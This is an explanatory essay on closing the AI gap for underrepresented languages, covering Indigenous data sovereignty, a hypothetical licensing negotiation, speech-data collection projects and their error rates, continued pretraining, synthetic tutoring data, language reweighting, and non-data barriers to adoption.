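Data sovereignty can mean that a country's laws govern the data held there, which would have left the decision in Zimbabwe with the government. Indigenous data sovereignty instead gives authority to the people the data is about. Te Hiku bases its claim partly on Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises a right to maintain, control, protect and develop cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions.

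The best-known guidance is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019:

- Collective benefit: the community as a whole should gain from the data, and not just the people who collect it.
- Authority to control: indigenous peoples should decide how others collect, store and use data about them.
- Responsibility: those who work with the data should show how it supports the community and help its members build the skills to use it.
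- Ethics: the community's own view of harm and benefit should guide decisions, including decisions about future uses.

The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance complement the FAIR principles, which ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A speech archive could satisfy every FAIR principle while a foreign company took all the profit. Under CARE, the archive might stay closed to that company but open to local schools.

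Authority to control data also requires somewhere to keep it. Mathieson (2026) reports in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* that a Māori organisation launched its own storage network, independent of the government, in June 2026. The network has seven sites and room for 11 petabytes, according to NBR's *Māori data finds its fortress*.

The harder problem is deciding who speaks for a community. One Māori speaker quoted in *The Spinoff* rejects the idea that an individual can own data, because information about a family or tribe belongs to many people. If so, one person's consent may not be enough to release a family history. But giving the decision to the group can silence members who disagree with its leaders. The five tribes behind Te Hiku have long-standing institutions for making such decisions, but Bengali speakers, who are spread over two countries and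 a large diaspora, have no body that could accept or refuse an offer for all of them.

### A company asks for a community's recordings

Imagine a language with 40,000 speakers, whose radio station holds 1,200 hours of recordings. About 900 hours are news and interviews, 200 are family histories and 100 are ceremonies. A large company offers $150,000 for permanent use of all the recordings and says it hopes to release speech recognition within two years.

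Someone who thinks absence is wrong in itself would welcome the company's interest but might be disappointed by the offer. A speech recogniser learns to turn sounds into words, so it could transcribe an elder's account of a famine without making that account available through any chatbot. Keeping the accounts, with their speakers' names, in a form that people and later models can use would do more to have the speakers recognised as sources of knowledge. Keeping the ceremonies private would not be unjust.

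An instrumentalist would estimate what the offer is worth. Suppose 12,000 people struggle with the national language, and the tool would be worth $15 a year to each of them for five years, or $900,000 in total. The company has only expressed a hope, so the station might put the chance of the tool appearing at one half. That makes the offer worth $450,000 plus the $150,000 payment, or $600,000. If building its own tool would cost the station $2 million, selling looks better, unless the expected harm, such as from the police using the tool to monitor calls, exceeds $600,000.

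Supporters of data sovereignty would first ask whether the station has the right to agree. The people it recorded in the 1990s consented to a broadcast, not to training a model, and some have died. The station also couldn't withdraw from a permanent licence if the company were sold or changed its plans, and removing one group's recordings from a trained model is difficult. On these terms the station should probably decline. It can change its mind next year, and on the instrumentalist's own figures it may be able to get a better offer.

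A better contract might cover only the 900 hours of news and interviews, and only where speakers or their families agree. It could last three years, ban surveillance and resale, give the community free use of the tool, and make the company pay a penalty if the tool is late. People from all three camps could support these terms, for different reasons.

| Condition | If absence is a wrong in itself | If only costs matter | If control comes first |
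|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Treats speakers as people with something to say | Keeps out recordings whose release could hurt someone | Is required before any use |
| Control | Lets the community decide how to present itself | Prevents harmful uses and preserves bargaining power | Is the main point of the contract |
| Benefit | Includes recognition of the speakers' knowledge | Is the reason to sign | Must reach the whole community |

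The agreement would end if the company guaranteed an excellent free tool but insisted on a permanent licence. An instrumentalist would probably sign, because 12,000 people need the tool, while a supporter of data sovereignty would refuse. If all 40,000 speakers were comfortable in the national language, the instrumentalist would see little reason to spend money on their own language, but someone who objects to absence in itself would still see a reason to.

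The company may also have already taken 300 hours of the station's broadcasts from the web. An instrumentalist would see that as a reason to accept payment for the rest, since refusing now protects less. Supporters of data sovereignty would want the company to account for those 300 hours before discussing any others.

Speakers may also disagree with each other. Younger people who have moved to the city might want speech recognition on their phones, while the elders who made the recordings might want them to stay at the station. The CARE principles give the decision to the community, but its members would still have to agree on who should decide.

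## What has narrowed the gap?

Even when a community agrees to share its speech, someone must pay to record and transcribe it, and a developer must use the recordings well. Projects usually report hours of speech and numbers of languages, but these measure only how much data they gathered. To tell whether a remedy has narrowed the gap, we need to check whether a model worked better for the speakers afterwards. Most evidence of this kind comes from speech recognition, where researchers can compare a model's transcript with a person's.

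### Recording new speech

African Next Voices collected 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages across Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). Its leaders explain in The Conversation's *African languages for AI* (2025) that people read sentences aloud and talked freely about subjects such as farming and health. The project drew on the ideas of Masakhane, a network of African researchers that treats speakers as colleagues. Speakers, with or without formal training, help choose and translate texts and judge the resulting models.

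*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kenyan team paid speakers about $16 for each hour of speech that passed the checks, and transcribers $38 an hour. An accepted hour of reading took 800 to 1,000 sentences, and people read about 350 in an hour of raw audio, so a reader might have to record for two or three hours to earn the $16. A Nigerian translation project, *NaijaS2ST* (2026), paid $15 for about 250 sentences, three to four times as much per sentence.

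Speakers' pay is a small part of the cost. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* puts the Gates Foundation's grant for African Next Voices at $2.2 million, or about $240 per hour of speech. At that rate, 100 hours in each of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages would cost $49 million. The real figure would be higher because Meta also funded the project and languages without a standard spelling are harder to transcribe.

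The Kenyan speakers were not typical of the country. About 64% had been to college or university, and only 2.6% had no more than primary schooling. The recording app often failed on older, cheaper phones, which shut out some people who wanted to take part. Farming makes up the largest share of the recordings, but a speech recogniser trained on them may still work poorly for farmers who left school early.

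*WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google project of the same name that recorded speech with universities and companies in Africa. Participants described pictures in their own language, which produces more natural speech than reading aloud. The African partners led the collection and own the data. Only about a sixth of the recordings have transcripts. A model can learn from the rest what a language sounds like, but not how to write it down.

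| Project | Speech for recognition | Languages | Licence | Pay | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Next Voices, Kenya | 3,005 hours | 5 | CC BY 4.0 | $16 per accepted hour | Amount of data |
| African Next Voices, South Africa | About 3,000 hours | 7 | CC BY 4.0 | Varied by language | Error rates |
| WAXAL | About 14,100 hours, 2,340 of them transcribed | 19 | CC BY 4.0 | Paid transcribers | Error rates |

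India's Project Vaani is much larger, with a target of more than 150,000 hours of speech. It collects recordings district by district, so it should pick up local varieties that a count of languages would miss. It covers over 100 languages, but its target is set only in hours.

CC BY 4.0 lets anyone use the recordings, including for profit, as long as they give credit. The Kenyan team also forbids surveillance and exploitation, but it is unclear how the team could enforce this under such a permissive licence. In *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) chose the same licence for the South African recordings, but they acknowledge that it can undermine community ownership. They point to two newer African licences, NOODL and Esethu. NOODL sets different terms for users outside Africa and other developing countries, while Esethu puts licence fees back into new data and local jobs.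 Both are meant to address the concerns about data sovereignty that led Te Hiku Media to keep its archive closed.

Finding existing material is cheaper than recording more. In December 2024 Common Crawl launched its Web Languages Project, which invites speakers to submit websites in their languages for its crawler to visit. This could help languages whose sites have few links from elsewhere, but not languages with hardly any sites. Common Crawl's account of the project doesn't include the number of pages added. The Mozilla Data Collective, a subsidiary of the Mozilla Foundation, lets dataset owners share their data on their own terms as an alternative to scraping. Its chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, calls training on scraped language data an "original sin", according to the Associated Press article *Gates Foundation aims to make AI accessible to more languages* (2026).

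### Did the recordings improve speech recognition?

Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

A version of OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 223% on the South African team's Setswana recordings. The rate can exceed 100% when a model adds many words nobody said. After the team fine-tuned the model on other speakers' recordings, its error rate fell to 13%.

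Fine-tuning helped less for models that had started out better. Across WAXAL's 19 languages, it cut Whisper's average error rate from 122.5% to 51.2%. MMS, a Meta model designed for smaller languages, improved only from 51.2% to 42.3%. The largest drops therefore partly reflect how poorly Whisper handled these languages before fine-tuning.

Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026), a separate team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University's African campus, also trained models on WAXAL. In *WaxalNet*, they found that the best existing model covering all 19 languages got 52.3% of words wrong. A smaller model from the same family, fine-tuned separately for each language, got 31.5% wrong. Its error rate was 11.2% in Luganda but 69.2% in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular speaker would experience. In Lingala, MMS, which was not trained on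 the new recordings, did slightly better than any of the fine-tuned models.

These tests used new speakers but the same kind of recording, people describing pictures. On a different collection, in which people read sentences aloud, the average error rate in six languages rose from 36.7% before fine-tuning on WAXAL to 42.0% after. A developer who wants to transcribe news bulletins could therefore make a model worse by training it only on casual speech.

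The South African recordings, which mix reading with free speech, produced a model that worked better on other recordings. Its error rate was 24% on its own test and 29% on an older collection of read speech. A model trained on the older collection had an error rate of 14% on its own test and 71% on the new recordings. Variety in the training data seems to matter as well as quantity.

Marivate and colleagues also tested how much each additional batch of recordings helped. The table gives word error rates for some of the seven languages and the average for all of them.

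| Language | 50 hours | 150 hours | 250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | 39.6% | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| Xitsonga | 24.6% | 17.4% | 12.7% |
| Tshivenda | 17.6% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| Average of seven | 26.9% | 19.6% | 17.9% |

Increasing the recordings from 50 to 150 hours cut the average error rate by 7.3 percentage points, and the next 100 hours cut it by only 1.8. A funder who can afford another 100 hours may therefore do more good by starting on a new language than by adding to one that already has 150. But each model was trained on its recordings only once, so models with more hours also trained for longer. Training the 50-hour models for longer might have closed part of the gap.

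### Meta's system for 1,600 languages

Meta applied the idea of spreading data widely when it built Omnilingual ASR, the family of models that did best in the WAXAL comparison. As Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Omnilingual ASR*, Meta first trained a model on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, so that it learned to recognise patterns of sound. Meta then trained it on transcribed speech, including new recordings from over 300 languages, with about ten hours for each. Local organisations recruited and paid the speakers.

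The resulting speech recogniser covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had covered before. Keren and colleagues counted the languages in which it got fewer than 10% of characters wrong.

| Transcribed speech used in training | Languages tested | Languages below 10% character errors |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 95% |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 36% |

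Ten hours therefore looks like a useful first target for a new language, though the test is lenient. If errors fell at random on five-letter words, a model with 10% of characters wrong would get 41% of words wrong. In practice errors cluster, so the share would be lower. For many of the languages, the test recordings are probably of people reading religious texts aloud. Olufemi and colleagues' figure of 52.3%, for the largest Omnilingual model on spontaneous speech, is a better guide to that model's performance on ordinary conversation.

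Speakers of a language outside the 1,600 can give one version of the model a few recordings with transcripts and ask it to transcribe more, without any further training. In a test on 32 languages that Meta had held back, this version had a character error rate of 14.4% with ten examples, compared with 26.3% for the best model without examples. This method can produce a first draft of a transcript from little data, but Olufemi and colleagues found that such examples did not replace fine-tuning in the language.

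Even a well-funded project had trouble with labels. When Meta asked a second supplier to check small samples from 206 languages, the supplier found problems with the language codes for 20 of them. The web collections described earlier have the same fault, but Meta could ask the speakers.

### Further training of an existing model

Few universities or governments can afford to train a large language model from scratch, but they can download a publicly available one and continue training it on text in their own language. The model has already learned grammar, facts and reasoning, mostly from English, and much of its ability in the new language comes from transferring what it learned. The new training may overwrite some of its earlier abilities.

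A Brazilian team used this method for Portuguese. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, started with TinyLlama, a small model trained on English. They then took these steps:

1. They selected pages from three Common Crawl archives whose language data included Portuguese.
2. They extracted the main text and left out menus and other clutter, which cut the amount from about 100 billion tokens per archive to 45 billion.
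3. They removed near-copies, about 40% of the remaining pages.
4. They built classifiers for Portuguese to pick out educational and scientific text and to detect toxic text.
5. They continued TinyLlama's training on the Portuguese collection of about 120 billion tokens.

The resulting model, Curió, outperformed Tucano, a Portuguese model of the same size that another team had trained from scratch. Almeida and colleagues attribute this to Curió's earlier training in English, although the two models were also trained on different datasets. In a separate comparison, further training in Portuguese worked better than further training in English.

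Portuguese has far more text than most languages that need help. *UnifiedCrawl* found 600 megabytes of Amharic, which would equal only about half a percent of Curió's collection even if every byte counted as a token.

Further training can also make a model worse at the job people want it for. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, April 2026) tested models as tutors for ten African languages. Four of the models had received further training on African languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 marked the answers out of 100.

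| Model family and size | General model | Africa-centred model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4 billion parameters | 55.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 58.5 | 33.4 |
| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | 59.9 | 32.3 |

The fourth Africa-centred model scored 40.5, below even a general model with one billion parameters. But the test was about teaching English-speaking beginners, with explanations in English. Only one of the four marking criteria was accuracy about the language and culture. The others were following instructions, giving a complete lesson and writing coherently. A model could know more Yoruba than before and still lose marks because its English explanations had become worse.

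Belay and colleagues suggest this mismatch as a cause, along with the code, mathematics and synthetic text in the models' further training. Their result is a good reason to test a regional model on its intended task before using it, but it doesn't show that the African-language training failed to teach the languages.

### Translated and synthetic text

Developers can also produce training text by machine translation, and the effect depends on the direction. Translating Yoruba pages into English gives the model Nigerian subject matter in a language it already handles well. The caption experiment described earlier showed the benefit of this for pictures. Translating English pages into Yoruba gives the model more Yoruba to read, but the subject matter is still foreign and the text contains translation errors, like the machine-translated pages already on the web.

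Synthetic text has the same weakness, since a model that handles a language poorly can't write good examples in it. Belay and colleagues tried to limit the errors by starting from dictionaries, which exist for about three quarters of the world's languages. They collected 194,792 entries, and native speakers corrected the scanning errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote about 38,000 tutoring conversations based on these entries. For about 31,000 other questions, it wrote a good answer and a smaller model wrote a bad one.

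The researchers fine-tuned two general models on the conversations, then trained them on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. Llama's score rose from 58.5 to 69.9 and Gemma's from 59.9 to 65.9. Training on the pairs alone helped much less than training on the conversations, presumably because a model can't learn many new words from being shown which of two answers is better.

Another measure, of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, also rose for both models, but more for Gemma than for Llama. The test questions came from the same process as the training conversations, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected style. Native speakers judged the quality of samples acceptable, but no students took lessons from the tutors, so we don't know whether anyone would learn more Hausa or Zulu from them.

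### Giving small languages more weight

A developer can make a model read a small language more often without adding any text to the collection. A common method is to raise each language's amount of text to a power between 0 and 1:

share of training = (text in the language)^α ÷ sum of (text)^α over all languages

Suppose a collection has 1,000 pages in English for every page in Amharic. With α = 1, Amharic gets its natural share of 0.1%. With α = 0.5, the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 32, and Amharic's share rises to 3.1%. English's share falls only slightly, from 99.9% to 96.9%.

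The model now trains on each Amharic page about 31 times as often, although repeated text soon loses its value, as the *ATLAS* formula showed. Reweighting requires almost no extra resources, but repeating a page about farming won't teach the model medical words.

*WaxalNet* shows why developers may need weights. Olufemi and colleagues trained one model on all 19 languages, then trained it for four times as long. Its error rate in Tigrinya, which had many recordings, fell from 40.5% to 36.7%. In Acholi, which had few, it rose from 33.1% to 35.0%. The comparison changed the length of training and not the weights, so it doesn't show whether weights would fix the problem. On average, the shared model's error rate was still within about one percentage point of that of 19 separate models, which would cost far more to store and maintain.

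### The Gates Foundation's coalition

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google, the OpenAI Foundation, and African and Indian organisations such as Masakhane, Digital Umuganda and AI4Bharat. The partners aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years, according to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*.

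Within a year, the partners plan to speed up work on open language data, tests of progress, usable applications, and safeguards for privacy and consent. They have promised to report on their progress. The statement sets no budget for the coalition and no targets for individual partners. The foundation pledged $1 billion for AI the week before, but that money is for its wider work in health, education and farming. The Associated Press reports that the coalition hopes to reach its goal by coordinating existing efforts better, which could, for instance, keep two funders from duplicating recordings of the same language.

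The partners also haven't said how well a tool must work before they count a speaker as served. Yoruba speakers might count today if the measure is Claude Fable 5.2's exam scores, but they might not if it is a test of spoken conversation. A target counted in people also favours large languages. A partner could add 80 million speakers by improving a tool's Tamil, or a few thousand by doing similar work for a small language in Papua New Guinea.

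Another unresolved question is how to combine open data with community control. The statement supports both open licences and data sovereignty, but a community that wants to approve each use of its recordings can't release them under a licence that allows every use.

### How much low use would remain if the data were good?

Even an excellent model in their own language doesn't help people who have no electricity or phone signal. In New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026), Akash Kapur and Gillian Rosenberg argue that the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it is a more serious challenge than improving the most advanced models. They draw on interviews, surveys and case studies, and point to scarce resources, weak state capacity and fragile institutions in the Global South.

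By a rough calculation, these other barriers appear large. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* cites Microsoft figures showing that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption rises quickly but benefits remain unequal* cites an earlier Microsoft study, which found that nearly half the world lacks the basics needed to use such tools.

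Suppose half of working-age people in the Global South lack these basics. The 14.1% who use AI would then all be in the other half, so 28% of that half would be using it, a higher share than in the Global North as a whole. For the Global South to catch up without connecting anyone new, use in the connected half would have to rise to 49%. Better language data might raise it somewhat, but data alone would be unlikely to raise it that far.

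Language still matters. People who already have a good connection are probably richer and more likely to read English or French, so they may need local-language tools least. Many people who are still offline would need them as soon as they got a connection, so good data would become more useful as electricity and internet access spread.

Running the models is also an obstacle. The most accurate model in Olufemi and colleagues' comparison needs 10.5 gigabytes of memory and takes four to five minutes to transcribe one minute of speech on a single processor thread. A lighter version works faster than people talk and needs 3.2 gigabytes, but its average error rate is 35.0% instead of 31.5%. Either would be too much for many of the cheap phones that couldn't run the Kenyan recording app.

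Public services face their own obstacles. The Atlantic Council argues that turning a promising demonstration into a lasting system depends on things like procurement, staff training and a plan for when something goes wrong, rather than on more technology. A clinic in Uganda could now get a Luganda speech recogniser that transcribes nearly nine words in ten correctly, at least for people describing pictures. Before using it with patients, the clinic would still need to test it on medical conversations, find the money to run it, and give a nurse time to correct its errors.
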